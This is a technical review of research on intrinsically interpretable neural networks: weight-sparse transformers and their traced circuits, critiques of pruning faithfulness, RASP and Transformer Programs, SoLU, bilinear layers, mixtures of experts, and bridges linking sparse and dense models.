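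In the second step, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, with a positive constant as its query at the last token. For instance, if the match between query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, the opening mark receives about 95 percent of the head's attention, or e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20). With a type of +1 for double marks and −1 for single ones, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95 at the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

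Treating the query as constant is a simplification, which the researchers tested on general Python code. Fixing the query raised the model's average loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant preserves most of what the query contributes, even outside the task. They also found that some nodes keep the same meaning on ordinary code and others don't.

The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance. That would help researchers find behaviours nobody has thought to test.

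This account meets the four criteria for mechanistic explanation better than a list of concept contributions in Steerling does. It refers to neurons and weights in the model, gives every step from the opening mark to the closing one, and lets researchers predict what changing a step would do. For example, flipping the sign of the type channel should make the model close the string with the wrong mark.

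### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model must end a row with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit first marks the open brackets. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value entry of an attention head in layer 2 adds these up, so the entry is active only at open brackets.

The same head then averages this value over the text. Its query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. It writes the average to a single residual channel, which represents how deeply nested the list is.

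A second head, in layer 4, applies a threshold to this depth. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a fixed alternative to the tokens that can absorb attention but adds nothing to the output. When the depth is low, the sink receives nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the depth is high enough, the head attends to the tokens instead and writes a positive value that raises the score of the double closing bracket.

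The model measures how common open brackets are, not how many are still unclosed. Suppose the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold for a nested list is 0.15. The table shows what the circuit would predict for four texts.

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | Yes |
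| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket | No |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray open brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two brackets | No |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of error in the complete model, not just in the circuit. When they lengthened nested lists, the model began to close them with a single bracket, and these failures became more common as the depth channel's value fell. A code comment with unmatched open brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Lengthening the lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

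This is the best evidence in the study that one of the circuits is real. The researchers predicted the errors from their account of the circuit, and an account that merely fitted the original examples would have given no reason to expect them. The errors also occurred with all the other nodes active, so they can't be an artefact of ablation.

The diagram of seven nodes and four edges simplifies the circuit. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. For example, an attention block in layer 3 mainly amplifies the depth signal. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss on general code by 0.0007, while removing it entirely raised the loss by 0.004. The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition, though it seems harmless here.

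The main parts of this circuit have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Someone who started from the weights would therefore have to separate a handful of relevant edges from about 1,500. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to find without examples of the task.

The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, is only partly understood. When the code sets a variable called "current" to an empty set, one head copies the variable's name to the token for the set. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. The seven query, key and value entries involved have 100 edges. All three tasks were among those that looked simplest, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

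### Circuit size, scale and cost

In their main quantitative test, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicts general code about equally well. They pruned both models for every task at a range of target losses. At the same loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged it.

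Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's size is only a proxy for how well people can understand it. A circuit with few edges may still include nodes that nobody can interpret, or nodes that do several jobs at once. The circuits for their harder tasks do contain such nodes, although less often than dense models do. They consider it one of the method's main strengths that a circuit applies to all examples of a task, not just to one prompt. Explaining one large circuit may be more useful than explaining thousands of small ones for individual prompts.

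Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model is more capable and easier to interpret, because training can choose from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero weights on average. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

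Nobody has yet kept the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues also report in their survey. Larger models may also do things that need larger circuits. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a summary by Gao and colleagues, asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour to involve very large and complicated circuits, and they think automated tools may be necessary to interpret them. Capable models may also perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

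The other obstacle is the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation, for both training and use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. It is therefore often faster to multiply by all the zeros than to skip them, even though a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the others together perform about 60 trillion.

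Better software would make training more efficient. The optimiser currently stores and updates numbers for every weight, including those set to zero, many neurons die during training, and selecting the largest weights takes a lot of time. But Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips, because each weight would need its own route from memory to the arithmetic unit, and the wiring would take up space that a dense design could use for calculation.

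To avoid this cost, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each intermediate value between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron in a sparse model. On GPT-2 and several Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method typically needed fewer connections than competing methods to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. It also used less than 1 percent of the data those methods needed to train their replacements.

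The product AB only approximates W, and Yan and colleagues score each circuit against the approximated model. In most of their tests, they replaced one matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and they had to retrain the nonzero values. The method takes much less compute than training a sparse model, but it loses a sparse model's main advantage, which is that the readable weights are the model's own.

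### Whether pruning finds what the model uses

A circuit can be small, easy to read and sufficient for a task even though the full model solves the task differently. This can happen because pruning puts most of the network into an unusual state and then keeps the parts that perform the task in that state.

Gao and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires first that swapping two values of a node makes no difference if they mean the same thing under the explanation, and second that replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on normal text makes no difference. Mean ablation checks only one replacement, the node's average value. In early experiments, the second requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

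For the first requirement, the researchers replaced each node in a circuit with a switch between two fixed values, so that its exact strength would not matter. This worked for only some tasks. The depth channel in the bracket circuit, for instance, needs at least three values to distinguish text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Sparser weights made circuits smaller but generally made the replacement work less well. If circuit size and the success of the replacement both capture part of what makes a circuit understandable, sparsity does not improve all of it.

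They nevertheless defend mean ablation. They think an abnormal activation should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the method is more likely to make a good circuit look bad than the reverse. They also prefer it to activation patching between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

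The defence seems right for nodes removed at random, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations of nodes for one that gives a low loss, and the search can exploit abnormal activations that happen to help. Drori (2026) found several cases where this seems to have happened, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on short English stories, with about a million nonzero weights each. One task was to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for this task and for a similar one with two names, which matches the main result of Gao and colleagues. For a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

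Drori then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsensical one, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model had learned this task, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning thus produced an ability the intact model lacked, so good performance after pruning can't by itself show that the model uses the circuit.

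Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the intact model. In one, an attention head that normally attends from the last word to the name attended equally to every word after pruning. The pruned head still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only at names, but it omits the step that locates the name in the intact model. In other circuits, pruning changed what individual nodes represented. One node switched from being active for male names to being active for female names.

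The task with two names shows why such differences matter. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. But every pruning example paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used this wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, while the intact model gave it 81 percent.

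Part of the problem seems to come from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose many nodes together push 10 units towards the right answer in a stream of size 20. If a pruned circuit pushes only 1 unit but the stream has shrunk to size 2, rescaling makes the two pushes equally strong. Drori prevented this by keeping the scales from the intact model. The circuits then became much larger, and they generalised better in one sparse model but worse in another.

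These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori points out. Drori's experiment also differed from OpenAI's in using smaller models, tasks in English, and ablations that mostly set nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though matching a pronoun to a name would then have taken about 100 nodes.

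Drori's criticism applies less to OpenAI's bracket circuit than to the 16-fold difference in size. The bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the intact model, which an artefact of pruning probably wouldn't do. The 16-fold difference depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks, and nobody checked most of those circuits by hand. The researchers pruned the dense model in the same way, so the comparison is fair in one sense. But if a sparse model is wider, the search has more nodes to choose from and perhaps more chances to find a small circuit that the model doesn't use. The necessity test reduces this worry by showing that the intact model depends on the circuit, but it doesn't remove it, because a circuit can contain important nodes and still combine them in the wrong way.

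A reply to Drori's post suggests a better test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, instead of ablating them all at once, and tries to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because certain nodes are all missing together would fail this test. The adversary needs some restrictions, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Repeating the comparison of sparse and dense models with this test would show how much of the 16-fold difference is real.

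### Reading single weights

Pruning starts from a chosen task. In *The Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Are Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all the text a model normally handles.

Their method sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model looks at these places and writes short Python rules that try to identify them, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where f is true and measure the loss L(f). They also do the opposite, keeping the weight only where f is false, and measure L(not f). If L₀ is the loss of the intact model and Δ is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, then

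recovery r = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / Δ

inverse v = 1 − (L(not f) − L₀) / Δ

score = min(r, 1 − v)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. Restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0001, so r is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, so v is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if r is at least 0.75, v is at most 0.25, and the rule holds for at most half of all tokens. A rule that picked half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5. In OpenAI's sparse model, restoring one weight only where the rule about "import" and "from" held recovered the weight's whole effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

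A rule could still fit a weight by luck, especially if the weight has a tiny effect. For their strictest measure, the researchers therefore scored each weight on ten separate samples of new text and counted it only if the result was reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. They applied this measure to OpenAI's model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

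| Model | Weights | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The abstract of one version of the study gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 percent. The conference version gives 17 to 35 percent, compared with 5 to 9 percent for dense models. These figures apparently reflect a looser test, in which a description has to work on new text but doesn't have to hold up across repeated samples. The looser test matters especially for dense models, because most of their weights that seem interpretable fail when the sample changes. Differences between samples account for about half of the variation in scores among Pythia's weights, but only 10 to 15 percent in the sparse models.

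The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. When the researchers used other language models to write the rules, the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points but the order stayed the same. The choice of text may also affect the results, since OpenAI hasn't released its training data and the study used another collection of Python code. Neuronpedia, a public site with pages on the same model's neurons, found that ordinary Python datasets contain many words the model never saw in training. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly made little sense until the site simplified the code.

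Single weights can also reveal more than a neuron's activations. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect digits in general, but the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other things. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speaking, such as "whispered". Some of its weights respond to such verbs, while others suppress the neuron for "thought" and "believed".

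But these rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most name only one token or its neighbour, and none can express that a word is the subject of a sentence. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit helps prevent a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The measured rates are therefore probably too low. Higher rates would still not explain the circuits, because this weight's role makes sense only together with the neurons and the attention head it works with.

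## Networks that convert to programs or use simpler building blocks

Researchers still have to find a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer before they can explain it. Stricter designs can restrict the parts of a transformer so much that the trained network translates directly into code. Milder designs change only one kind of building block, which makes them easier to scale but leaves more to interpret.

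### RASP and Tracr

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. RASP has two types of variable: sequences, with one value for each position in the input, and selectors, which mark pairs of positions. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to each value, treat each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. The "select" operation compares every pair of positions and creates a selector marking those that meet a condition, much as attention matches queries with keys. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions, and "selector_width" counts those positions.

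A program that counts how often each letter occurs needs only two lines:

same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)

count = selector_width(same)

For the input "hello", each "l" selects both positions with an "l", and each of the other letters selects only its own position. The result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

RASP also has the limitations of a transformer. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its "select" operation can only compare two positions at a time. A RASP program therefore shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. But someone has to write the program, and Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language.

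Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It works out which values each variable can take, converts each operation into neurons or an attention head, and arranges these into layers. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses. For example, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks each "x", and one holds the fraction. A layer of neurons marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks, rather like the head that measured nesting depth in OpenAI's bracket circuit.

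Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods because their mechanism is known. If a method reports a circuit in a compiled model, researchers can compare the circuit with the program the model was compiled from, which they can't do with an ordinary network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for such tests, one with 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote and one with 86 programs and their compiled models.

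However, compiled models don't show which algorithms training finds, because a programmer chose the algorithm. They are also unrealistic because they have no superposition and often have more layers than they need. A method that fails on them is probably unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network. Two techniques make compiled models more realistic while keeping the programmer's algorithm. For some models, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a later technique that gives compiled models weights distributed like those of trained models.

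### Training a network that becomes a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a restricted transformer to learn an algorithm, then converted it into Python. The residual stream of a Transformer Program consists of separate slots, each holding one named variable, such as the token, its position or the output of an earlier head. Each attention head or layer of neurons reads particular slots and writes its result to a new one, so nothing overwrites or mixes with an earlier variable.

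Each attention head learns to use one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It also learns a rule that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value, such as "if the current token is a, look for a position whose previous token was a". The head copies the value variable from the nearest matching position, or from the first position if none matches. A second type of head counts the matches instead. The neuron layers become lookup tables with two input variables, so a table has 64 entries if each variable has 8 possible values.

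Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with a probability for each option and uses mixtures of the options. Lowering a "temperature" setting during training concentrates the probability on one option, and the final program keeps only the most probable option for each choice. At the end, a linear classifier scores each possible answer by adding up a weight for each variable. These weights remain ordinary decimal numbers.

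In one toy task, the input alternated letters and numbers, and the model had to recall which number had followed a given letter earlier. A two-layer program with one attention head per layer solved it perfectly. Through training alone, its two heads formed an induction-head circuit.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

A counting task shows how readable these programs can be and how they can fail. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained programs to label each symbol in a sequence with how many times it occurs, so the input 1, 5, 1, 2 should give 2, 1, 2, 1. In one program, the rule for the symbol 4 selects every position that contains a 4 and adds 1 for each. The classifier then turns the count into an answer.

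This program got every sequence in its test sample right, but it failed on an input of seven 4s in a row. It counted seven at every position but answered six, because the training data had no example with the answer seven and so the classifier had no such label. Lee and colleagues read the code and found that the counting was correct and the last step was wrong, which they could not have learned from the incorrect output alone.

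Another program of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, about one in 8,000, so a test on a few thousand random inputs could easily miss every failure. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all of which answered every possible input correctly. Testing every input gives unusually strong evidence, but only for sequences of up to seven symbols.

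Training can also produce a different program from the one a person would write. A natural way to sort numbers is to count how many are smaller than each one and use this count as its new position. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 10 goes first. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines that was more than 99 percent accurate. The program is readable, but they found that it uses a collection of heuristics rather than a single sorting algorithm. One head checks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling most later ones. If it finds a 4, for example, it raises the score for 4 at positions three to six.

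### Accuracy and length

The table shows the best programs for seven tasks. The lengths are for the 2023 programs after automatic simplification shortened them; the originals had between 324 and 9,975 lines. Lee and colleagues retrained programs for the same tasks and measured how often the whole answer was right, as well as how often individual tokens were.

| Task | Lines of code | Token accuracy, 2023 | Token accuracy, 2026 | Whole-answer accuracy, 2026 |
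|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 160 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Count symbols with the same frequency | 423 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Sort | 635 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | 713 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Check one type of bracket | 892 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check two types of bracket | 733 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 666 | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |

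The inputs were at most 16 tokens long for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks. When Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but it fell more for the Transformer Programs, which were over 50 percentage points behind in the hardest case.

The results on real text look better. In finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a Transformer Program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a method that gave each word its most common label. On four text classification datasets, the programs were within three percentage points of ordinary transformers or slightly ahead. But on two of them, classifying film reviews and separating objective from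 subjective sentences, a model that ignores word order did about as well as both the programs and the ordinary transformers, so those two tasks are weak evidence that Transformer Programs can handle language.

Some of the failures come from training rather than the restrictions, because people can write correct programs that training doesn't find. For example, reversing a sequence needs only two layers with one head each, but a model of this size trained from a random start reached only about 24 percent token accuracy on sequences of up to 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues set the model's attention rules and choice of input variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9 percent and the third reached 80.8 percent.

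Lee and colleagues found a related problem, which is that a model can be accurate while it uses mixtures but lose that accuracy when they are replaced with definite choices. Partway through training on addition, one model got 90.5 percent of whole answers right while it still used mixtures. The program extracted from it at that point got the answer digits right in only 14.2 percent of cases.

A Transformer Program meets the four criteria for mechanistic explanation, since the code includes every step from input to output. The complexity moves into the length of the code, the lookup tables and the classifier weights. The symbol-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have over 2,000 lines and 96 learned attention and neuron components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. At the second position, all contributions but one add up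 to 15.89 for 3, the correct answer, and 15.80 for 4. The remaining contribution comes from a component that correctly counts four 4s, but the classifier converts this count into −8.58 for 3 and −1.45 for 4, which makes the total for 4 much higher.

This is a complete causal explanation of why 4 beat 3, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the whole ranking algorithm. A correct program might also be long. The one they wrote by hand uses a lookup table whose size grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of symbols. For seven positions and six symbols, the table has about 118,000 entries.

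### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) left training unrestricted and tried to recover a program afterwards. They rewrote small GPT-2-style transformers in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for each path information can take through the network. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalisation step. But the number of paths grows exponentially, so the full program is useless to a reader.

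They therefore pruned the program and, where possible, replaced its learned matrices with simple rules such as "key equals query". They accepted the simplified program if it matched the original network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90 percent of inputs. When the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training, this method often produced a short program, such as one that finds the majority symbol by counting or one that copies text with induction heads. It didn't work for networks that failed on longer inputs.

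This fits a conjecture that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short RASP program. Such programs describe functions that are easy for a transformer to represent, which is one reason to expect this (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023). The result suggests that unrestricted training sometimes finds simple programs. It is weaker evidence than an exact translation, because agreement on outputs shows only behavioural faithfulness, and Drori's experiments showed that pruning can change how a network does a task. Where the method failed, the network may have no simple program, or the method may have missed it.

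### Neurons that suppress one another

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the function that neurons apply to their inputs. In an ordinary layer, this function acts on each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest values by far the largest shares. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on the others comes out at about 3.5 once each value is multiplied by its share. A feature that puts 2 on each of four neurons has the same overall length, but comes out at only 0.44 on each. The network can therefore represent a feature more strongly by giving it its own neuron.

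SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU. They then trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each performed about as well as an ordinary model within 5 percent of its size.

To measure interpretability, evaluators read text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if they could find one rule within a minute or two that explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of such neurons from about 35 to 60 percent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the 64-layer model. Larger models may represent concepts that take longer to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in them.

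The normalisation step also lets the network get around the competition. In the example with eight neurons, it rescales both features to the same overall length, so the network recovers the one that SoLU had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues looked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations included many more unrelated words than before. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may hide others in small activations, where they are even harder to find than in an ordinary model. Performance recovered once superposition was possible again, which is also indirect evidence that networks benefit from it.

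Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. SoLU in particular encourages large, clean activations, so the measure probably overstates SoLU's benefit. Even if the measure were accurate, it would only describe what neurons respond to, not how the weights produce those responses.

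### Bilinear layers

Bilinear layers make the weights easier to analyse. In an ordinary layer, the effect of one weight depends on whether the ReLU or similar function lets the neuron's signal through, which differs between inputs. A bilinear layer has no such function. It computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them:

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ means that each entry of one list multiplies the corresponding entry of the other. Any output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and a symmetric matrix B contains all the weights. Its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ split the output into separate terms:

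y = xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

Suppose x₁ is 1 if an image contains a horizontal stroke, x₂ is 1 if it contains a vertical one, and the output is x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both are present. This equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first term corresponds to an eigenvector that raises the output most when the strokes occur together, and the second to one that lowers it when only one stroke is present. An analyst can find both eigenvectors from the weights without running the model.

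*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that bilinear layers perform competitively and that a few interpretable eigenvectors capture much of their structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found largely interpretable eigenvectors in a classifier of handwritten digits, but described its evidence as preliminary for a language model trained on short stories. It also showed that fine-tuning can convert an existing language model to bilinear layers, reaching the loss expected of a model that had them from the start.

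The eigenvectors of one layer are exactly equivalent to its computation, which is a clear advantage over a sparse autoencoder. But when the first layer's eigenvectors are expressed in terms of the final output, their number grows as dⁿ, where d is the width of the residual stream and n is the number of layers. A three-layer network with a width of 512 would have about 134 million. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are also orthogonal, so they can't match features in superposition one to one. And they only relate a layer's outputs to its inputs, and in a deep network those inputs may be just as hard to interpret.

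### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large layer of neurons with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses only a few experts to process each token. Developers use this design mainly because it lets large models run with less compute. It could also help with interpretability if each expert specialises in something people can recognise.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed a model called MoE-X to be interpretable. They observed that wide networks with few active neurons tend to have more interpretable neurons, and a mixture of experts is already wide and mostly inactive. MoE-X also keeps most neurons inactive within each chosen expert, and its router prioritizes the experts whose activations will be sparsest. On chess and ordinary text, they report performance comparable to dense models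 and better interpretability than methods based on sparse autoencoders. MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is weak by current standards, so this doesn't show that the design would be competitive with frontier models.

Some specialisation also appears without special design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes to compare standard mixtures of experts with dense models and found that the experts were less polysemantic than dense layers. Earlier research had disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in particular tokens. This study instead found experts that specialise in narrow linguistic and semantic tasks, and it labelled hundreds of them automatically without training a sparse autoencoder.

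*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used sparse autoencoders with about a million features. In every layer it examined, more than half of the features had a single dominant expert, which supports the idea that experts specialise. But even in a layer with 1,000 experts, this would average more than 500 features per expert, so a short label for an expert would leave out a great deal. The label also describes only what kind of input an expert handles, so how the router recognises that input and what the expert's neurons then compute would still need a separate explanation.

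## Whether findings carry over to ordinary networks

Gao and colleagues traced circuits in sparse models, which are too inefficient for practical use. These circuits explain the dense models people use only if those models work in a similar way. Sparse and dense models may learn similar circuits independently. Researchers can also train a readable model to match a particular dense one step by step, or rewrite the dense model itself in simpler parts.

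### Whether sparse and dense models learn the same circuits

Gao and colleagues find it plausible that transformers of all sizes learn some of the same circuit motifs, whether their weights are sparse or dense. If so, researchers could study small sparse models to learn what to look for in large dense ones. For this purpose, they would like to train a series of sparse models, up to roughly GPT-3's level of ability.

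Gao and colleagues have only preliminary evidence so far that findings from sparse models carry over to dense ones. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake as the sparse model, closing long nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues also found that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict.

Shared errors don't prove a shared mechanism. A token may be hard because of the text, since no model can reliably guess an arbitrary variable name, whatever circuits it has. The failure on long lists is more specific, but other mechanisms could also cause it. For example, a dense model would fail on long nested lists if it relied on an attention head that attends to the outer list's opening bracket, and that attention weakened with distance. Putting a long comment without brackets before a short nested list could distinguish the two mechanisms. The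 comment would dilute the sparse model's average and make it use one bracket too few. The dense model should still answer correctly, because the comment wouldn't change the distance to the outer bracket.

Looking inside a dense model is more informative. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained dense two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. The first layer attends broadly to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The first step resembles the averaging in OpenAI's sparse model, but the second differs because OpenAI's head only compares the depth with a threshold. The similarity is encouraging, but the dense models were tiny and trained only on brackets.

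Even networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same algorithm. Friedman and colleagues cite research that found, contrary to earlier work, that small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) learned qualitatively different algorithms.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers trained from different random starts. In the later layers, at least 98 percent of the sparse autoencoder features from one network had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The average similarity was 0.89. Yet predictions about the causal role of individual components did not transfer from one network to another, which the paper attributes to a rotation between the networks' internal spaces. Finding similar features in a sparse and a dense model would therefore not be enough to show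 that they have the same circuits.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to a dense one. They took a trained dense model and trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, one before each attention block and each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder f, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which converts it back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the values furthest from zero. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the residual channels of a working model, connected by that model's circuits.

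Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. One measures how accurately the bridges translate. If d and s are the dense and sparse activations at a bridge, it is the sum over all bridges of

error(f(d), s) + error(g(s), d)

where the error is a normalised squared difference. The other two losses come from hybrid runs. Either the dense model processes the text up to some bridge and the sparse model finishes, or the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses penalise differences between the hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model. With four layers, each model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose each block from one model or the other. Training covers only the hybrids that switch models once.

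The bridges allow a researcher to edit the dense model by way of the sparse one. She picks a channel in a sparse circuit and records its activation aₜ at each token t of the prompt, and its activation aₜ′ in a version of the prompt with a different answer. She then changes the dense model's activations by

strength × (aₜ′ − aₜ) × r

Here r is the dense direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, rescaled because the two models' residual streams differ in size. The strength runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which applies the full difference. For example, if a channel is +1 for double quotation marks and −1 for single ones, changing double to single at full strength subtracts 2r.

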